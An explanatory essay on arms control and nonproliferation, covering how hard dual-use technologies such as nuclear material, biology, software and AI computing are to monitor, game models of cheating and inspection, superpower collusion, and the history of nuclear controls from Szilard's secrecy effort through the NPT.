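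Cost needs some care, because the price of the most advanced version of a technology and the price of a fixed capability can move in opposite directions. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, as opposed to whatever the best system can do at the time. The best system may grow more expensive every year while last year's ability becomes cheap. Vaynman and Volpe treat low cost as one cause of integration, but it also determines how many people a monitor has to watch. Harris notes that hostile uses of computing were at first limited mainly by how few computers there were, and that by the time she wrote there were an estimated 15 billion devices connected to the internet. Weapons-grade nuclear material has remained difficult and costly to make. (The cost of fixed AI capabilities has fallen quickly, which limits how long anyone can withhold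 them.)

### Nuclear, biological, cyber

Harris's spectrum of dual-use technologies resembles one that the US National Academy of Sciences suggested for weapons in 2006. The Academy put nuclear weapons at the end where nonproliferation could achieve the most, cyber weapons at the other end and biological weapons in between. Governments' controls only partly follow this order. Harris lists many of the same kinds of control for nuclear and biological technology and only a handful for information technology, although of the three only civilian nuclear work is under international inspection.

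Vaynman and Volpe's theory would rank the technologies differently from the Academy. For them the easy cases are long-range rockets and early satellites, while nuclear technology is harder because its civilian and military uses look so alike. On their account, military and civilian ships are easier to tell apart, but nobody would try to restrict shipbuilding to a handful of countries. The Academy was asking how far a weapon can be kept from spreading, while Vaynman and Volpe ask how far states can verify a limit they have agreed. A government should ask both questions, because it may be able to deny a technology without being able to monitor it, or the reverse.

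Harris's explanation of the order also includes factors other than access. By August 1945 governments had seen what nuclear weapons could do, whereas she suggests that cyberattacks had not led to a concerted effort at control partly because they had killed no one. If she is right, nuclear weapons and software are at opposite ends of the order partly because governments were more frightened of nuclear weapons. A sufficiently deadly cyberattack could make governments more afraid of software without making it any easier to control.

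Nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can detect, but work on the other parts of a bomb has no obvious signature. Inspectors therefore concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium. Biology has no comparable bottleneck. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a website on defence, notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. The American biotechnology and drug industries opposed on-site inspections when states tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the attempt failed. The contributor also blames disputes over biodefence and export controls, so the technology was not the only obstacle.

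### Monitoring that people built

A government that rates a technology as impossible to monitor may be judging it only by today's instruments. John Maurer makes this objection in *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018). Sceptics had argued that limits on nuclear weapons were easier to verify than limits on cyber weapons. Maurer replies that nuclear limits did not look easy to verify in 1946, when the United States thought cheating would be so hard to detect that only an international authority controlling uranium from the mine onwards could prevent it. The Soviet Union and others rejected that plan, and some people concluded that nuclear arms control would never work.

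Governments and scientists spent decades building the means to monitor nuclear tests. In 1958 American and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva proposed a network of seismic sensors that would pick up possible nuclear explosions and tell inspectors where to look, so they would not have to search whole countries. But some American scientists doubted that the sensors would detect small explosions hidden in rock or large caverns, and Soviet leaders resisted the inspections. The 1963 test-ban treaty therefore exempted underground tests and banned only those that the Americans trusted their radiation sensors to detect.

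Seismology improved, partly because of digital computers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange geological and testing data, which made underground explosions easier to measure, and in 1976 the Soviet Union accepted some visits by American inspectors. The test-ban treaty of 1996 provided for on-site inspections and a permanent organisation to run the sensors, which can now detect tests even in North Korea.

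Satellites took similar effort. Engineers at the RAND Corporation, an American research group, were thinking about them in 1946, but early attempts to send back television pictures produced little more than blur. In the late 1950s the CIA turned to panoramic cameras and film that returned to Earth by parachute. The government also had to create new agencies to run the satellites and interpret the pictures.

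Maurer is right that nobody should treat the difficulty of monitoring as fixed. Vaynman and Volpe do not really contradict him, because they hold monitoring equipment constant to isolate the effect of the technology. Their data also include technologies that moved from one case to another. Rockets and firearms became easier to distinguish, while satellites, drones and biotechnology moved into the dead zone. Rockets may become harder to distinguish again, since Iran and China have launched satellites from mobile launchers. Scharre and Lamberth think policymakers can improve the chances of arms control by shaping how a technology develops. The superpowers did something like this by accident when they put missiles in silos to protect them, which also made the missiles easier for the other side to count.

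But Maurer's examples are more encouraging for some technologies than for others. It took about a quarter of a century to get from the plan of 1946 to the first limits on long-range missiles, and a cheap technology could spread everywhere in that time. Satellites and seismographs were also unusually useful because they work from a distance. Governments could learn more about each other without letting foreigners into their factories and bases, which made detection easier without making the problem of disclosure much worse.

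### What could be built for software

Software is hard to monitor from a distance. Satellites cannot see a program, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost, so inspectors cannot count the copies. To find out what a program does, an inspector has to read it or run it, which may reveal what makes it valuable. A cyber weapon, for example, often depends on a flaw that the target has not yet repaired, and if a state shows the weapon to a rival's inspectors, the rival can repair the flaw. Even an honest inspection goes out of date quickly, because the owner can install a different version the next day.

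Better tools could still reduce how much an inspection reveals. *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes "verification zones", in which third-party inspectors would examine a limited part of a system's software to check whether any AI in it could control regulated functions. An inspector might then confirm that an AI program could not fire a weapon, and would not need to see how the rest of the weapon worked. The scheme would need a way to prove that the inspected software was the software in use, and states would have to trust that the inspected part was the part that mattered.

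Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among their 24 technologies, but they expect it to fall in the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, and both will be built into so many other things that states will not want to show each other how they work. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) likewise considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest over it as an industrial competition for computing power, chip factories and talent.

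However, two of those three inputs are physical. The War on the Rocks contributor thinks the computing used for the most advanced AI "sits uneasily" between the easy and hard cases, because a training cluster consists of thousands of advanced chips in one place. Inspectors might be able to check how many chips a site has without reading any software. But a cluster that trains a model for a weapons designer looks much like one that trains a model for a bank, so counting chips could help enforce a limit on total computing but would do very little to enforce a ban on military use. It would also miss a model already trained and copied elsewhere.

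For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreeing on what states may do instead of what they may have. A rule against attacking hospitals' computers, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a program. They admit that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. It also has to know who attacked, and Harris points out that the source of a cyberattack is often unknown. If governments want to do for software what the seismologists did for nuclear tests, it may be more realistic to develop better methods of tracing attacks than a way of finding hidden code.

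## Judging whether states will accept restraint

A government may be able to monitor a weapon and still decide to build it. Forecasts can encourage that decision, because anyone who foresees a dangerous weapon also foresees that a rival may get it first. Suppose scientists in two hostile countries report that a new weapon will be feasible within five years. Each government might prefer that neither had it, but would be worst off if only the other did. If neither can see what the other is doing, both may start work as a precaution.

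Soviet and American leaders seem to have reasoned like this after 1945. Carl Robichaud, who makes grants for work on nuclear risks, quotes Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving Soviet foreign minister, in the magazine Asterisk. Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, because Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko said this some forty years later, so it is weak evidence of what Stalin thought. But if Stalin expected Truman to keep the bomb, promising not to build one would have left the Soviet Union behind for good.

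Racing is still an odd way to settle the matter, since it is expensive for both sides. If two governments can roughly predict how a race will end, they could agree on that balance in advance and save the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why governments rarely do this. (Vaynman also co-wrote *Dual Use Deception*.) They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that wants to be believed can allow inspections.

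### When cheating pays

A small model helps to show what an agreement needs. Take a state that has promised not to build a weapon and is considering building it secretly. Let g be what it gains if nobody finds out, L what it loses if the others catch it, and d the probability that they do. Cheating brings in g with probability 1 − d and costs L with probability d, so the state does better by keeping its promise if

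dL > (1 − d)g.

Suppose, as an illustration, that g = 10 and L = 20. Then d must exceed 10/30, or one third, so the monitors do not have to catch most violators. If the weapon were four times as valuable, with g = 40, they would have to catch more than two thirds.

A larger L would also help, but a punishment deters only if the other side would carry it out. In Coe and Vaynman's more elaborate model, a state that complies gets better terms in its disputes with the other side, but loses them if caught cheating. The other side will never offer terms that leave it worse off than having no agreement, which limits how much a cheating state can lose.

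The time it takes to build the weapon matters too. Suppose monitors have a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret programme. A state that needs three months to finish has a 27% chance of being noticed, which is too low to deter it in the example above. If it needs three years, the chance is about 98%. This is why, according to Coe and Vaynman, a country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring than a beginner. They also point out that an agreement allowing a country a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing it none, since a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power far less.

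### What a state would be giving up

The gain g depends mostly on how useful the weapon is, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important influence on whether states want arms control. They separate an agreement's desirability from its feasibility. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value weighed against what they call its perceived horribleness, meaning the injuries it causes, the civilians it kills, or the danger it poses to stability or the social order. Feasibility depends on whether states agree clearly on what they are forbidding, whether they can comply and verify that others do, and how many must take part.

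States gave up almost nothing by prohibiting weapons such as bullets that leave glass in the body. Surgeons cannot find the glass with X-rays, so these bullets add to a wounded soldier's suffering, but they do not put him out of action any better than ordinary bullets. States find it much harder to give up a weapon that can do something no other weapon can, even if it is horrible.

Scharre and Lamberth do not conclude that states will restrain only useless weapons. Battleships were among the most valuable weapons of 1922, and the naval powers limited them mainly to avoid an expensive arms race. States give up less under a limit on numbers than under a ban, because each side keeps most of its ships.

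Judging military value from past cases can be circular, because once states have abandoned a weapon, it is easy to conclude that the weapon was never much use. Governments deciding about a weapon that does not yet exist have even less evidence, and those unsure of its value have a reason to keep working on it until they know.

States are also more likely to keep to a simple rule. "No gas" leaves less to argue about than a rule allowing some gases in some places. Scharre and Lamberth think that once a war has begun, fear of retaliation restrains armies more than the world's disapproval does. If so, a state that gives up a weapon entirely may also give up its best means of making others keep to the rule in wartime.

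### The security cost of inspection

In the model, any agreement would work if inspectors could make d high enough, because however tempting the weapon is, some probability of detection below 100% makes cheating not worth the risk. Coe and Vaynman reach the same result in their model, where the two sides could always make a deal if inspection revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating.

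But inspectors also see things that their government could use in a war, such as how few shells the inspected state has in its stores. Suppose restraint saves that state 6 and inspection harms it by 10d, so more thorough inspection does more harm. At d = 1/3, the lowest level that deters cheating, the harm is 3.3 and the state still comes out ahead. It would accept any d up to 0.6. If the inspected sites hold more secrets and the harm is 24d, inspection at d = 1/3 does 8 in harm, which is more than restraint saves. The state would then accept a d of at most 0.25, which is too low to deter cheating, so no deal is possible.

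Spies and satellites can make an agreement possible in the second case, because they don't require the inspected state to let anyone in. If they already give a detection probability of 0.2, and the state loses only from what inspectors add, its loss falls to 24 × 0.13, or about 3.2. If they give a probability above one third, the two sides need no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement without inspections a closed deal and one with inspections an open deal. They count the first SALT agreement as closed and attribute it to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe later put more weight on changes in how the rockets looked.

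The small model treats the harm as a loss to the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman describe a problem of trust that also affects the inspecting state. Once that state learns where its rival is weak, it may prefer attacking to keeping the agreement, and it cannot convincingly promise not to. Their main model lets only one side arm, but they show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.

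Their clearest example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Spying could not provide it. Iraq had already hidden much of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one, and outsiders found out only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Inspectors therefore needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes.

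The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

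Coe and Vaynman overstate their case when they say that without this trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. By their own account, Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspectors would have hindered that. But the recordings are good evidence that fear for the regime's safety was a large part of its reason for refusing.

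Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because they might reveal the poor condition of its own forces. Spies could check the limits on large warships, which took years to build, but not limits on aircraft and armies, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production and conscripts could quickly be called up. France insisted on inspections for any limits on aircraft or armies. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some British stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers worried about how France would react, because Britain had promised at Locarno in 1925 to help defend it against German attack. The powers reached no agreement on air or land forces.

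Negotiators can ease the trade-off by finding a less revealing way to inspect. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, with inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. From 1986 the Americans proposed stationing inspectors at only one missile factory, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the gate without revealing details of other missiles. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

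Soviet leaders had also decided by then that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat this assessment as a cause of the treaty. But the desire for a treaty may partly have caused the assessment, since Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, badly wanted to cut the cost of the arms race and had a reason to play down the risks.

A neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but that did not keep the CIA out. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme avoided some of the difficulty by focusing on places with fewer other secrets. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but did not have easy access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.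 Critics complained about this gap, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have rejected anything more thorough, and that imperfect monitoring can be enough, as it is in the model.

### How many states have to agree

So far the model has included one state that might cheat, but denial depends on every important supplier holding back. Suppose, again for illustration, that each supplier has a 2% chance of defecting in any year, independently of the others. The chance that five suppliers all hold back for a year is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90%. For forty suppliers it is 45%. Over ten years, the chance that all five hold back falls to 36%.

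Real suppliers don't act independently. Once one sells, the others lose business by holding back and no longer prevent anything, so a first defection makes a second more likely. A war or a change in prices may also tempt several at once. This clustering can improve the odds that nobody defects in a given year. If the forty suppliers always defected together or not at all, and each still had a 2% chance of defecting, there would be a 98% chance that none did. But if they did defect, there would be forty sellers instead of one.

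The calculation also treats all suppliers alike, although one may sell a complete enrichment plant and another only a few valves. It treats the 2% chance of defection as fixed too, but a large power can lower it by offering an ally protection or threatening to cut off aid. If such pressure reduced the yearly chance to 0.2%, the chance that none of the forty defects in a given year would be 92%. Scharre and Lamberth note that agreement is easier when a few states hold most of the military power, and one reason may be that those few can pressure others to comply.

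### Rivals who deny others the bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons from the 1960s, although they were each other's main enemy. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the two states could have promoted a nonproliferation treaty as early as the 1950s. They didn't, because until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting certain allies have the bomb.

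Coe and Vaynman argue that experience changed the superpowers' minds. France and China became more troublesome allies as they acquired nuclear weapons, and both superpowers concluded that a client with its own bomb was harder to control. But neither wanted to restrain its clients while the other armed its own, so they had to act together. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden.

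Coe and Vaynman think that most countries willingly accepted restraint, because they preferred going without the bomb to living among many nuclear states. The two superpowers could not have coerced the whole world, but they could put pressure on the few countries that were unwilling. The willing countries relied on that pressure, since a country has less reason to abstain if it expects its neighbour to get away with building a bomb.

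The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this account of the motives. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of recent work on proliferation, he argues that trouble with France and China mattered less than the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. Washington could accept sharing some control of nuclear weapons with its European allies while American territory was fairly safe, but once that safety was gone, any ally that could start a nuclear war endangered American cities. He thinks the Soviet Union was worried about West Germany all along.

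Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, after West Germany had signed, Moscow did not criticise it. This supports Nuti on what the Soviet Union wanted, but it does not show that American officials had the same reasons, and the superpowers could collude without sharing a motive. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees their arms control more broadly as one tool for containing challenges to their joint dominance, challenges that both thought could make war between them more likely.

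On any of these accounts, the two superpowers denied others the bomb when it suited them, and both made exceptions. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for the time being. By then Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that Coe and Vaynman designed their model for a world with two superpowers, and asks whether China would be as willing to collude. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* gives a discouraging answer for now. Russia and China once supported sanctions against North Korea and helped negotiate with Iran, but they now resist pressure on both countries, which have been supplying Russia with arms for its war in Ukraine. The United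 States also made cooperation harder by leaving the Iran agreement in 2018 and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The institute believes all three powers would still gain from working together, but the prospect of such gains did not stop two of them from helping their allies' nuclear programs in the 1950s.

### A deal or a preventive war

When a state goes on building a weapon despite such pressure, its rivals can offer it more to stop, put up with the weapon, or attack before it is ready. Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, work out when an offer can succeed and compare the results with the history of negotiations over nuclear programmes. They find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without it, probably because avoiding that conflict makes the deal worthwhile to both sides. If the rival would have put up with the bomb anyway, it has less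 reason to offer anything to prevent it, and the state building the bomb has less to fear from carrying on.

Bas and Coe expect deals mainly when a programme has barely begun or when the rival believes the programme is close to success. An early deal can rest on the threat of sanctions, but a late one rests on the threat of immediate attack and has to be more generous, presumably because the state is giving up a bomb it almost has. In between, sanctions may no longer deter cheating, and an attack may not yet seem urgent enough for the threat to be believable.

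A government that expects its rival to offer more once it is close to having a bomb has a reason to refuse an early deal and keep building. The rival would do better to convince the government that no such offer will come, but this is hard because by then both sides will prefer a late deal to war.

Waiting also increases the chance of a mistake. In Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the rival sees the programme only imperfectly and, if there is no deal, attacks when success seems imminent. It may underestimate the programme's progress and fail to attack before the bomb is built, or overestimate it and fight a war over a programme that was not close to success.

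In the same model, measures that delay a programme or help outsiders to monitor it can encourage a state to pursue the bomb. One possible reason is that a rival who expects a slow programme and a clear warning sees no need to attack early, which makes the first years of work safer for the state.

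## Building controls around nuclear material

The first attempt to stop the atomic bomb from spreading began before anyone knew how to build one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces it to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. In England in the early 1930s, Szilard worked out that a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more, might be possible. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they found secrecy foreign to science and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

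In January 1939 Szilard heard in New York that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

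The fact worth keeping secret was the average number of neutrons released by each fission. By mid-March Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had put it at about two, just enough to make a chain reaction seem possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication a matter of scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

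At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris and Britain. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that a bomb was possible and that anyone could keep it secret. A rival American group at the Carnegie Institution agreed too, and Szilard's friends enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*.

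Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, refused. He disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues also expected industrial power long before a bomb, and they needed to publish first to attract money for power development. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. Szilard had written to Joliot in February promising a cable, but none came for weeks. Fermi had written two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the Carnegie group had beaten the French to their discovery, so Joliot thought the secret was already out.

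On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission; the true figure is about 2.5. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, alerted their governments, and official research followed. Weart thinks the secrecy plan nearly succeeded, but even if Joliot had agreed, the secret would probably not have lasted long. Two groups had found the neutrons independently within weeks of each other. Only a few laboratories could do the experiment in 1939, but Germany had capable physicists who already knew about fission.

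Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. Fermi and the student had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping this secret, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually asked Fermi not to publish. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting the element now known as plutonium. But in June, two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process Turner had described.

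Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just joined a National Research Council committee, and he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before they printed them. Within weeks his group controlled what American fission researchers published, without any government involvement. As the German army was defeating France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such control six months earlier.

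The carbon measurement is the best evidence that the secrecy mattered. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Germany never attempted a project on the American scale, so publishing the American result seems unlikely to have changed the course of the war, though Weart suggests it conceivably could have. The secrecy also depended on the German mistake, because anyone with the right equipment can measure a physical property such as neutron absorption. The Soviet Union later made the plutonium for its first bomb in a reactor that used graphite, a form of carbon.

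### The material a bomb needs

Fissile material is much easier to control than knowledge. A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country cannot get either from information alone. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the used fuel. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* estimates that developing a useful enrichment capability would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, even for a country with stolen designs. About 110 states could make some of the ordinary components that go into nuclear facilities, but only 15 have enrichment or reprocessing plants.

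Inspectors can also measure the material. The amount of uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the amount that leaves in the product and the waste, and the operator has to explain any shortfall. Measurements are never exact and inspectors check only a sample, so they can be confident but not certain that nothing is missing.

Most nuclear power stations also use enriched uranium, although at a much lower level than a bomb does. A country can therefore build an enrichment plant for a lawful purpose and do much of the work towards a weapon without breaking any rule. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and 993 are not. To reach 90% enrichment, roughly the level used in weapons, the country has to remove about 992 of those 993. It has already removed about 809 at 3.67%, the limit Iran accepted in a 2015 agreement with six other powers. At 60%, it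 has removed about 988 and has only about four left to remove. Counting atoms is a crude measure of the work, but it shows why a stock of partly enriched uranium saves so much time.

Breakout time is analysts' term for how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the 2015 agreement and at least a year under it. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran built up a larger and more highly enriched stock of uranium. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the figure at one or two weeks. These estimates leave out the time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon, which could be many months, and they assume the country has decided to make one.

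New technology could also make the bottleneck easier to get through. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. GE Hitachi, the company behind it, had boasted that such a plant would be smaller and use less energy than existing ones. Those features might also make a secret copy harder to find. According to Acton, the commission considered the effect on proliferation the executive branch's responsibility, and the executive branch ignored it. The only assessment by anyone who knew the process in detail was reportedly GE Hitachi's own, which was seven pages long, including three pages of biographies of its authors. Acton claims only that nobody in government tried to find out whether the licence was a mistake.

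### The plans of 1946

The first proposal for controlling nuclear material was also the most ambitious. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, and his committee asked five consultants to work out how international control might operate. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, started from the declaration that Truman and his two allies had made the previous November. Like the Chicago scientists, the consultants thought secrecy did not offer adequate protection.

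*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also rejected a treaty under which nations would run their own nuclear plants and inspectors would look for cheating. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous work itself and leave safer activities to nations and companies. Under the plan in the chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, the authority would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. Inspectors would then have had a simpler job. Any national enrichment plant would have been illegal, so they would not have needed to judge whether it was for electricity or bombs.

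The plan was weakest on the transition. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, and Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The authority would take control of mines first, then of industrial plants, and only later of work on explosives. The United States could keep making bombs until some later stage, with no date set. A Soviet leader would have had to put his uranium under foreign control while the Americans still had the only nuclear weapons.

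Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, made it even harder to accept. The consultants had left out punishments to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented the plan to a new United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would simply prohibit nuclear weapons. The Americans wanted controls working before they gave up their bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs prohibited first.

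The commission adopted the American principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the New York Herald Tribune's story, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko still objected to losing the veto and would probably oppose the plan in the Security Council, where he could veto it. The two sides never agreed, and the authority was never created. If Gromyko was right that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, removing Baruch's penalties would not have saved the plan.

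Acton sees a different weakness in the consultants' reasoning. They argued that inspectors could not prevent a nation from cheating, but did not consider that the risk of discovery might deter it from trying. He finds this odd because their own scheme relied on deterrence for its protection. Later governments settled for inspections meant to deter cheating, partly because they would not accept anything stronger.

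### Atoms for Peace

Under a 1946 law, the United States refused to transfer nuclear technology to any country, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949 and Britain in 1952. In December 1953, President Eisenhower changed course in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. The United States would now share nuclear materials and technology for peaceful use, and he proposed an international agency to help. Acton attributes the change more to Cold War strategy than to any new confidence in inspection.

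Eisenhower imagined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly as a bank that would take fissile material from the nuclear powers and distribute it for civilian use. The IAEA never did this, but its founding statute also let it apply safeguards to nuclear trade between two countries if both asked. Safeguards are inspections and accounting to detect diversion. These early safeguards covered only the reactor or material supplied. A country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor, train its engineers there, and build a second reactor that nobody inspected. Safeguards of this kind still apply to some facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan.

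Atoms for Peace helped to spread the ability to make bombs, but it also created the inspectorate that later monitored that ability. According to Asterisk, the programme sped up the construction of facilities that could produce bomb fuel. Without it, some countries would have developed the same technology later, perhaps without any inspection. It is hard to say whether the spread of the technology or the inspection had the larger effect. But the programme gave suppliers something to offer countries that agreed to inspection, which a policy of denial would not have done.

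### The treaty and its bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended inspection from individual imports to whole countries. The two superpowers cooperated on it partly to restrain their own allies. The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a device before 1967, and everyone else. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return, all members promised to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

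The promise of disarmament had no deadline, and a US official at the time called it "an essentially hortatory statement" that "presents no problems". It has since caused problems, because when other members propose stronger inspections, many developing countries reply that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. Acton compares safeguards to a burglar alarm, since inspectors cannot stop a government from taking its own uranium. The alarm is useful only if other governments respond when it goes off. The agreement also sets no limit on how much uranium a country may enrich or to what level, as long as the country declares everything. A country could therefore assemble nearly everything it needed for a bomb without breaking the agreement.

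The treaty did not bind countries that stayed out, and in its early years these included France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. Even in member countries, inspectors mostly saw what governments chose to show them. The drafters of the safeguards agreement had apparently assumed that producing fissile material was too large an operation to hide.

### India's test and the suppliers

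In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its promise did not include IAEA inspection. The test showed that suppliers of nuclear technology could not rely on a buyer's promise alone.

Exporting countries responded by tightening the conditions of sale. That year they published a "trigger list" of items they would export only if the buyer put them under IAEA safeguards. A smaller group of exporters met in London, agreed on voluntary guidelines for the most sensitive technology, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1976 President Ford suspended commercial reprocessing in the United States, and his successor, Jimmy Carter, extended the suspension indefinitely, hoping other countries would follow. France, Japan, Russia and Britain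 reprocessed anyway.

Each government in the suppliers' group licenses its own exporters, and no international inspector checks the licences. The group had no power over suppliers outside it, and at first its lists did not cover most of the ordinary industrial equipment that a weapons programme also needs. It added a list of dual-use goods in 1992, after learning how much Iraq had bought from Western companies. A. Q. Khan's network had meanwhile found other ways to evade the controls. Members can also make exceptions by agreement. In 2008 they exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, although the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test.

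Supplier controls did at least prolong the bottleneck. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that developed much of the world's enrichment technology, has sold centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as sealed "black boxes", so the operators cannot learn the classified details of the design. But Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all based their plants on technology stolen from Urenco.

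### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the treaty and let IAEA inspectors visit its declared facilities throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme at other sites. The IAEA already had the legal right to investigate undeclared activities, but it had few practical means of finding them. It had never claimed that its visits to declared facilities would uncover secret ones.

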